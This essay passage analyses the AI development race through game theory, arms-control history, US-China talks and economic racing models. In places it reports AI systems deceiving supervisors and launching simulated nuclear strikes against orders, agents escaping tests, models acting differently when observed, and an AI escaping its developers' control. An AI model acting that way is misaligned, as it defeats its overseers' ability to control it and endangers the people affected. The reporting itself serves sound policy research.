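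Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The only change in the table is that a crash is now worse than giving way. A still wants to press on if B will hold back, but does better to give way if B is sure to press on. Each side therefore tries to convince the other that it will never swerve, and they crash if neither does.

Kluth applies both games to AI. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, OpenAI and Anthropic, or the United States and China, would be safer if they slowed down together, but each fears that the other will cheat. Kluth argues that Chicken fits better and is more frightening. He borrows the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither would deliberately burn himself to death, but each can raise the risk of an accident to frighten the other. Kluth adds that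 AI may also start the fire without either of them striking a match.

Whether the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a game of Chicken depends on how dangerous the players think it is. Suppose that being left behind is worth 0, and that racing each other is worth 1 if nothing goes wrong. When both race, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster that each would rate at −19, while a country racing alone has time to be careful. Racing against a rival who also races is then worth (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−19), or 1 − 20*p*. If *p* is below 5%, this is more than 0, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *p* is above 5%, being left behind is better than racing, and the game is Chicken.

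Two governments in the same race can therefore have different incentives, depending on how large they think the risk is. A government that puts it at 1% will press on whatever its rival does, while one that puts it at 10% will give way if it is certain that its rival won't. So the government that takes the danger more seriously is likely to lose, which gives both a reason to seem less worried than they are.

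The remedies differ too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side needs to be able to detect the other's cheating and respond to it. Repeated play helps. If A cheats once and B never trusts A again, A gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later one (1 instead of 3). A then does at least as well by holding back if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. Kluth attributes the stability of nuclear deterrence to repeated play. But Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, points out that such cooperation requires players who care about the future, a game with no fixed end and actions that everyone can observe. AI developers can conceal much of what they do, and if one of them could win permanently, there might be no later round.

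In Chicken, it helps most if the two sides talk before either commits itself and keep accidents from looking like attacks. Punishing cheats matters less, since nobody wants to press on against a rival who is certain to do the same. Convincing a rival that the danger is real also changes the game more than it would in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a very low *p*. But if a country makes that case too well, its rival may expect that country to be the one that swerves.

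Kluth hopes that the United States and China could instead play a third game, Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. In the first table, this would mean reducing the 4 for pressing on alone to 2. Each side would then hold back if it trusted the other to do so, and inspections might be enough to keep an agreement going. But President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests that he still values pressing on alone at 4.

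### Bans, threats and inspectors

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Conquest has become much rarer since then, though nuclear weapons and trade may explain part of the change. The Charter restrains the strongest countries least, because the council's five permanent members can veto any action. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine.

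*Deterrence* means persuading an enemy that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. It works without a court or a police force. Nuclear deterrence became more stable in the 1960s, when both superpowers had weapons that would survive a surprise attack, for example in submarines. Neither could then escape retaliation by striking first. In 1972 they agreed to limit their defences against missiles, because a country with good defences might be tempted to strike first and rely on them to stop whatever missiles its enemy had left.

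Arms control sets limits that both sides accept, and inspectors check them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts solved this problem with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The two missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart without opening anything.

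The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia later refused to resume them and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving no binding limits on either country's nuclear arsenal, according to Averre (2026), in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*.

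Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. He met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The 1985 statement helped lead to the INF Treaty two years later, but the new one set no timetable and did not mention cuts, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. Trump said afterwards that limits would be "very hard" to negotiate (The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*).

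China has more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and it wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts any limit. A limit at present levels would suit the countries that are ahead. The Soviet Union objected on similar grounds in 1946 to the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to a RAND study cited by Hatz, the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The study contrasts the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further. That treaty has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today.

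### Inspecting companies, and not inspecting at all

The treaty banning chemical weapons took effect in 1997, and 193 countries belong to it. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites, because many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary uses. Each member must pass laws requiring its companies to report what they produce. By July 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria is the worst failure so far. It joined in 2013 after a nerve gas attack near Damascus, and the inspecting organisation later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons.

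The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Governments negotiated inspection rules during the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets.

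Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons why countries have never agreed on inspections for biological weapons. Companies as well as governments do the relevant work, people all over the world can do it, and most of it has peaceful uses. All three are true of AI. The chemical weapons treaty shows that private ownership and peaceful uses do not rule out inspection. But a chemical factory is large and leaves physical traces, while a small laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe and later destroy the evidence.

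Negotiators have sometimes banned only what they could check. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear tests, but underground explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes without visiting the site. The Americans asked for seven visits a year and the Soviets offered at most three. In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but still allowed them underground. This ended most of the radioactive fallout but not the arms race, because both sides kept testing underground.

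### Hotlines and scientists

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, nearly 12 hours passed before Washington could read one message from the Soviet leader. The two governments set up a direct line the next year. Such a line can help when neither side wants a war but each might misread the other, as in the game of Chicken. It works only if somebody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

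Scientists also kept talking when diplomats could not. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto urging scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. The first meeting was held in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Gardels credits the Pugwash conferences with influencing several treaties, including the partial test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 limits on missile defence. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

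That influence is hard to measure. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still regarded missile defence as harmless, since it only protected people. Western scientists had been telling Soviet colleagues for years that it would drive both sides to build more missiles, and five years later the Soviet Union signed the treaty. But the United States was about to build a better defensive system than the Soviet one, which gave Soviet leaders another reason to sign. Scientists probably helped most by giving officials an argument they could use once they had their own reasons for an agreement.

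Gardels presents the International Dialogues on AI Safety as a successor to Pugwash. The group first met in England in 2023. In its Venice statement, discussed earlier, it asked for ways to check developers' claims without exposing their secrets. These could include independent audits, records kept by the software, and devices on AI chips that report how the chips are used. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group called for red lines that states could verify. The scientists can supply the methods, but many of their colleagues, unlike the physicists at Pugwash, work for companies that profit from the race.

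### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. A second meeting, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that the Chinese see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The two countries still agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

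The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026 after Anthropic's model Mythos proved exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, which alarmed Beijing as well. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence" and so uses a different name for the dialogue.

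A hotline for AI would be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Neither side's September statement defined what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

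A government can also report only the incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for passing them on (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). In the Medicare case described earlier, OpenAI itself may not have known for 54 days what its agent had done, and a hotline would not have shortened that delay.

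The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed a human must be involved in any major military action. He said this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the same week, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

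VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement Bessent described. Even a written agreement would be difficult to check. An officer who approves each of a computer's recommendations within two seconds is technically involved in the decision, and the satellites used to count missile silos cannot show how long the officer thought about it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, warns that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on such recommendations unless governments specify which decisions must stay in human hands.

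### The case for copying nuclear arms control

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, make the fullest recent case for nuclear arms control as the main model for AI. Their case covers only AI that armed forces develop or use. They give three reasons: the dangers are similar in size, nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on limits that each could verify, and AI researchers already understand the basic ideas of deterrence.

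There is also an argument for urgently limiting military AI. In a 2024 experiment, researchers had five language models play the leaders of rival countries, with choices ranging from trade talks to nuclear war. All five tended to escalate. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence, including nuclear strikes. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found that some deceived their supervisors and launched nuclear weapons against orders, and that better reasoning did not prevent it. These were games with general-purpose models that companies have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how a system built for an army would behave. But they do suggest that two countries could sign an agreement without either knowing what its own AI would do in a crisis.

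Their proposals include research on limiting the computing power that armed forces use to develop AI, with equipment that would let other countries monitor it. They think this would be less objectionable than limiting all AI, because it would leave civilian research alone. They expect computing power to be more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis to test. In the meantime they favour *confidence-building measures*, which reduce risk through openness rather than limits, such as telling other countries what a new system is for.

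An army could get around a limit on military computing alone by letting a company train a model in a civilian data centre and then buying the model. Defence contractors are already adapting the AI companies' general models. To close this gap, inspectors would have to visit civilian data centres too, and the limit would no longer be purely military.

Fujimoto and Benz discuss a second objection, that inspections may reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. An agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspected country becomes easier to attack. The neutron detector met both needs for missiles because it showed which missile was inside a container and little else. Inspecting an AI system thoroughly might require access to its files, and someone with access could copy them. Inspectors would also have to know that the files they tested were the ones the army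 was using, but an operator can replace the model in minutes.

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, whose objections Fujimoto and Benz also discuss, pointed out in 2023 that private companies are leading the development of AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. They added that software is easier to hide than a missile, and that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The first difference seems the least serious, because the chemical treaty already applies to companies through national law. Speed is a bigger problem. New START took about a year to negotiate, and missiles changed little in that time, but a definition of a dangerous AI system might be out of date before a treaty using it took effect.

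Political conditions for a treaty are also poor. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. Chinese leaders would therefore see a limit much as Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan. Fujimoto and Benz concede that a treaty may be premature, but reply that these obstacles make the danger more urgent. That is true, but it does not remove the obstacles.

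### Deterrence without a clear line

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a treaty. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed about to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking its data centres. No country would try to build such an AI, because each would expect to be sabotaged.

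Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can recognise. This scheme would require a country to act before its rival finished building something, based on an estimate of the rival's progress. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short forum post, objects that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight. A country that does not know how close its rival is has a reason to strike early, and in the worst case it might consider nuclear weapons. The post proposes a shared AI programme under international inspection, which would remove the fear behind such a strike but require far more trust than the two governments have shown.

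Other differences also make deterrence less stable. A submarine on patrol guarantees that its country can retaliate next year as well as today, but a rival could weaken the threat of sabotage by protecting its data centres better or spreading the work among more of them. An accidental failure in a data centre might look like sabotage and provoke a real attack. The threat of retaliation against a country would not deter an AI system that had escaped its developers' control.

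### Where AI resembles a weapon

The table answers the six questions for two kinds of weapon and for frontier AI.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who causes the harm, and who bears it** | A few governments; their enemies first, then possibly everyone | Governments or terrorists; possibly everyone | A few developers, or criminals using their systems; mostly outsiders |
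| **Cost of restraint against rivals** | Possibly defeat in war | Small, since the weapons are hard to control in battle | Possibly customers, a technical lead or military strength |
| **Whether outsiders can measure compliance** | Yes for missiles and bombers, less well for stored warheads | Poorly | Computing power, in part; risk, poorly |
| **Substitute** | Conventional forces, for some purposes | Other weapons | Weaker or narrower systems, for some tasks |
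| **Failures needed for disaster** | Possibly one | Possibly one | Possibly one |
| **Whether damage can be undone** | Not after a large war, though false alarms can teach | Not deaths, but officials may contain an outbreak | Not once copies of a dangerous model have spread |

Peace between states adds most to the lessons of clean air and disease control by showing that holding back can put a state at risk if its rival does not do the same. AI resembles weapons in this respect when the leading developers believe that being second is dangerous. They might be more willing to wait if they had reliable evidence that their rivals had also slowed down.

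AI is closer to biological weapons than to missiles in how hard it is to inspect. Its civilian uses are even more widespread than those of biology, since the same model may help plan deliveries for a supermarket and for an army. The chemical weapons treaty allows civilian uses by banning toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes and in suitable amounts, and governments could likewise ban particular uses of AI. Such a ban would be harder to verify, because inspectors can weigh a chemical but can seldom tell from outside what somebody is using a model for.

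Like the test ban of 1963, an agreement on AI could begin with what outsiders can see. The largest AI data centres are visible to satellites and use as much electricity as a city, so two governments could agree to announce their biggest training projects in advance, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce launches of long-range missiles. This would be much weaker than a limit on training, and it would not cover smaller projects, just as the 1963 ban did not cover underground tests. But each government would know when the other had begun a large project, and neither would have to hand over a model's files as proof.

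## Competition to be first, and how it changes the problem

In the earlier example of ten countries that each refuse to pay for a public good, every country keeps its own money, but none gains from the others' refusal. AI developers do gain from getting ahead of one another, because the first to arrive can win customers, investors and perhaps lasting control of a market. Like a polluter, a developer also bears only part of the harm it risks. But while a power station without a filter saves money and may undercut its competitors, it gains nothing by emitting its sulphur a year sooner.

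The theory of public goods explains why an AI developer takes too few precautions, but not why it rushes. Even if the developer had to pay for the risk it imposes on others, it would still have a reason to get ahead of its rivals.

### A model with a prize and a shared danger

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to separate the two forces in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan imagines three equal companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

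Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research, and research that makes its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the company chooses how much of the rest goes to capability research. If it chooses 50%, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Halving that share to 25% lengthens the period only to about 22 months, partly because the company's total computing power doubles every six months.

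The danger in the model is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control. Keeping a powerful AI model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk at each step up in capability. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both risks, and a year of it cuts the later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower company reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety, but spends more months exposed to the danger. Gan adds up the monthly risks into a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is about 1.39, which gives a 75% probability of catastrophe.

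At the end, one company wins a commercial prize that makes it worth four times as much as each of the others. Arriving first improves a company's chances but doesn't guarantee the prize. A year's lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a company one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys all of them. Each company therefore tries to maximise

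U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

The first factor is the chance that there is no catastrophe. The second reduces the value of profits that arrive late, where T is the number of months until the company finishes and r is 0.25% a month. B is what a company is worth without the prize, Π is the prize, and p is the chance of winning it. Slowing down usually increases the first factor but reduces the second. It also reduces p if the other companies don't slow down too.

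### Separating the two forces

Suppose the companies consider delaying by one more month. If a common rule delays all three together, none falls behind the others, and the only cost is that profits arrive a month later. The delay is then worth it to them if it lowers H by at least 0.0025.

A company deciding alone would accept a month's delay only for a much larger reduction in H. It counts the loss of its own business in a catastrophe but not the losses of the other two companies, so it counts a third of the harm and requires three times the reduction, 0.0075. It would also fall behind its rivals, which adds 0.075. The total is about 0.083, or 33 times what the three companies would require if they decided together.

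Gan then calculates what happens if one or both forces disappear. The length in the second row follows from his formula for arrival dates.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Still a contest, but each company counts all the harm** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **No contest, but each company counts a third of the harm** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
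| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The gap between racing and the common rule is 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first closes 91% of it, but if Gan first makes each company count all the harm, removing the contest closes only 39%. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the harm gives the prize three times as much weight as a company that counts all the harm.

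If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes the contest first, 20% if he removes it second, and 44% on average. The companies' neglect of one another's losses therefore matters slightly more than the contest in this case.

The common rule in the table is close to a complete halt and would last nearly six years. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by only 12 months, it could at best reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. A smaller prize for winning would reduce the probability about as much without any rule. If the winner were worth twice as much as each of the others instead of four times, racing companies would put only 8% of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%.

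Gan also finds that openness could stop the race. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish later and less fully, and foreign rivals could read the findings too.

### What the figures depend on

Gan calls the inputs illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured either. The importance of the contest is also partly assumed, because Gan supposed that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the value of a head start that would make them do so. The 91% therefore isn't an estimate of how real companies behave. The calculation does show that if companies went that fast despite that much danger, impatience and indifference to one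 another's losses would not be enough to explain it.

The model breaks down in some cases. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of a head start makes 50% the companies' best choice. The same is true if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, but in that case it is because the companies need no prize to go that fast. At 10%, a month's delay would lower H by only 0.0063, less than the 0.0075 a company would demand even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers put the danger at 5 to 10%, though they were not judging a full-speed takeoff. Anyone who agrees with them can explain much of the race by ordinary impatience and neglect of others, as with pollution.

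Each company in the model also picks one research share and keeps to it, so it cannot speed up at the end or react when a rival pulls ahead. The common rule maximises the companies' combined profits. It leaves out the lives of everybody else, who would probably want more caution, and the benefits of AI to its users, who might want less.

### Other models of the race

Racing models of AI go back at least to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains its model. Each developer chooses once how careful to be, and being careful lowers its score. The developer with the highest score wins, and the winner's precautions determine whether there is a disaster. Every developer therefore has a reason to cut its precautions, which encourages the others to do the same. A *windfall clause* is a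 promise to give away part of any enormous profits, which would shrink the prize. Gan's result for a smaller prize suggests that such a promise could make the race considerably safer if companies kept it.

In a newer model, companies can respond to one another as they go. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, consider two companies that can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace. Danger arises only when the leading company's AI is ahead of that knowledge.

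Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a company's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as a racing company. If both race, each company's profits grow by about 10% a year. If both keep to the pace of safety, they grow by about 5%. So when the danger from racing is below 5% a year, both companies prefer to race. A company whose rival will race anyway gives up 10% by slowing down, half of its own 20% gain, so it will slow down only if the danger is above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, each company does best to do what the other does, so either both racing or both holding back can last.

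By this account, a frightening enough danger can slow companies down without any rule, whereas Gan's three companies race even when the danger is 75%. One reason is that his companies cannot punish a rival for speeding up. Such punishment works only if companies find out in time, and developers often use new models internally for months before releasing them. If the two companies in the example discount future profits at 15% a year and the danger is 5.5%, then by Fudenberg and Koh's formula restraint collapses when a company can hide its progress for more than about a year. If the danger is 7%, restraint could survive nearly five years of secrecy.

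The 2016 paper reached the opposite conclusion about openness. In its model, the danger grows as developers learn more about one another's abilities, because a developer that learns a rival is close behind cuts its precautions further. The results differ because developers in the 2016 model make one choice and can never respond to what the others do. Real companies can change course every few months, so the newer result seems the better guide.

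In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) ask how many companies should be racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety, and the more companies there are, the larger the share of the industry's resources that goes to speed. In Gan's model, more companies also tend to mean more danger: the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

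This complicates the case for the chip tax discussed in the section on clean air. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few companies, it also makes a disaster less likely, because they spend enough of the extra on safety, so a chip tax could increase the risk it was supposed to reduce. With many companies, extra resources make a disaster more likely, and the tax would help.

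The models also differ on what one cautious company can achieve. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the three authors expect competitors to slow down in response to a company that credibly commits to caution, which may leave all the companies better off. Gan is less hopeful. If one of the three companies in his model nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if all three were bound by it. With a smaller prize, a modest slowdown by one company could even lead the others to speed up.

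### Would developers not die too?

A factory owner can live upwind of the smoke, but an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who built it. Matthew Barnett, commenting in May 2025 on the essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, concluded that AI developers do not face the usual problem of shared resources. They cannot push the harm onto outsiders, because their own employees and investors would lose everything in a disaster. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would reach nearly everybody whichever company came first. Barnett thinks companies appear to race because they disagree with their critics about how large the danger and the benefits are.

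Barnett based this on work by Charles Jones, the economist who estimated how much the United States should spend on AI safety. In the model Barnett cites, a single planner weighs growth against the risk of extinction. The planner has no competitors, so the model cannot show that several decision-makers would avoid a race.

A developer can take too much risk even if it fully accounts for its own death in a disaster. Suppose three developers together create a 20% chance of disaster. For each of them, winning is worth 10, losing safely is worth 6, and disaster is worth 0. If all three are equally careful, each has a one-in-three chance of winning if there is no disaster, and can expect 5.9 on average. If one cuts corners, the risk rises to 22%, but its own chance of winning rises to a half, so it can expect 6.2. If all three cut corners, the risk rises to 26%, none is more likely to win than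 before, and each can expect only 5.4.

In the example, Barnett would also be right if losing safely were worth more than about 8.6, because developers would then gain nothing by cutting corners. So the disagreement depends largely on how much worse it is to lose than to win. A company several months behind may have to sell its services at a loss, and some leaders fear what a rival would do with very powerful AI. Both suggest that the difference is large, at least to the people making the decisions. Barnett is probably also right that these people disagree about the danger, but this makes the race worse, because the least worried developer goes fastest and the others try to keep up.

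Some developers might keep building AI even if they expected it to do more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago News that a company that left the race would still suffer any catastrophe the others caused, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Limited experimental evidence suggests that personal danger is a weak restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players tended to copy what their rival had done in the previous round. They made fewer unsafe choices when the private risk was highest, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The players did not face death, so the experiment is better evidence of how rivals imitate one another than of how a frightened executive would behave.

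### Safety work that helps a company compete

Countries or companies can cooperate on safety while competing on capabilities, as the Venice scientists wanted, only to the extent that the two can be separated. *Safety-capability entanglement* means that some work that makes AI safer also makes it more capable, or requires capable AI.

The best-known example is a training method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. People compare two of a system's outputs, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. The researchers hoped this would help AI follow human wishes that are hard to write down as rules. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a language model trained this way to those from a model more than a hundred times larger without the training. Later that year the method helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

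One way to tell whether safety work is entangled is to ask whether a company that cared nothing about safety would still want it. Such a company would have little use for a report on how a rival's agents escaped from a test, a security measure that protects model files from theft but slows its engineers down, or a device that lets foreign inspectors check what its chips are doing. Developers can share these with little fear of helping a competitor. But the same company would want a method that kept an AI agent following its instructions throughout a week-long task, because customers would pay for a more reliable agent.

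Careless companies will adopt entangled methods without being asked, because these methods make money as well as reduce risk. But the profit also gives developers a reason to keep them secret, even though they are the safety methods that the least careful rivals would be most willing to use. Purely protective work is easier to share, but much of it will go unused unless somebody requires it.

Tests of dangerous abilities can help everyone prepare, for example by warning that a certain model can break into bank computers. But a company can also train its next model on a detailed set of hacking exercises.

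Some safety research requires powerful models. A tendency to behave differently under observation, for example, may not appear in weaker ones. Developers can therefore argue that they have to stay at the frontier to make it safe. This is partly true, but the same argument would justify building every new model, however dangerous. The developer's own staff also don't have to do the research, since a company could give outside scientists access to a model it has already built.

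Because safety and capability are entangled, it is easy to present progress in capability as progress in safety. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety tests, including a popular test of truthfulness, were closely correlated with the models' general ability. A company can then announce that its new model is its safest yet when it has only made the model more capable. A better measure would be how much safer the model is than others of the same general ability.

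Even research that improves only safety can lead companies to develop AI faster, much as drivers may speed up when they have better brakes. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same pace. But they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the probability falls only to 66%. In the cases Gan tried with more productive safety research, faster development cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. Safety and capability research also use the same chips, so a company that uses more of them for safety has fewer for its customers or its next model.

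### The calls to slow down, and the White House accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists also asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

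The September appeals are some evidence that developers feel trapped in a contest. If they were going at the speed they thought best, as Barnett argued, they would have little reason to ask for a rule that slowed everybody. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues in UChicago News that a company may want industry-wide rules because they relieve it of the pressure to keep up with rivals. But critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. Both explanations could be true, since a limit on the pace of development might make everyone safer and also make it harder for a newcomer to overtake the leaders.

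President Trump did not impose a limit. On 29 September he met technology executives at the White House, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms he offered them as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The meeting produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page signed by Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

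The accord describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor what its models can do and ensure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should confirm that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should test it independently, and a board committee should oversee all of this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord allows that the steps might one day become law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

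None of this limits how fast a company may go. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because a company would gain as much from a head start as it did before. But the accord could still reduce the danger. If audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe in his model would fall from 75% to about 54%. That would be a large improvement for a one-page agreement, but the accord does not require any particular amount of safety research. Adding a common limit on capability research to the same increase in safety research would lower the probability to 4.1%.

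Gan does not assess how well the audits would work. They might help most with failures like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI had left some of its usual safeguards off. An auditor who noticed this beforehand could have prevented a lot of damage without slowing anyone's research.

A limit on speed would be harder to arrange than an audit. Companies that agreed with each other to slow down might break competition law, and Gan mentions lawyers' concerns that even the accord's meetings on standards could cause legal trouble. He thinks the law could treat an agreement on the pace of research differently from one on prices, but doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless.

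Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2016 model, argued in the same discussion as Barnett that foreign developers could catch up if the government limited only American companies. He supports an international agreement but opposes an early pause by the United States alone, because it would use up a lead that the country might need later, when slowing down would matter more. Another participant replied that if the leader paused, a rival might relax, or might slow down because it had been copying the leader. Shulman accepted that having less to copy would slow the rival somewhat, but still expected the gap to close. The trade ban in the ozone treaty dealt with this kind of problem by making it costly to stay outside the treaty. The accord contains no comparable penalty.

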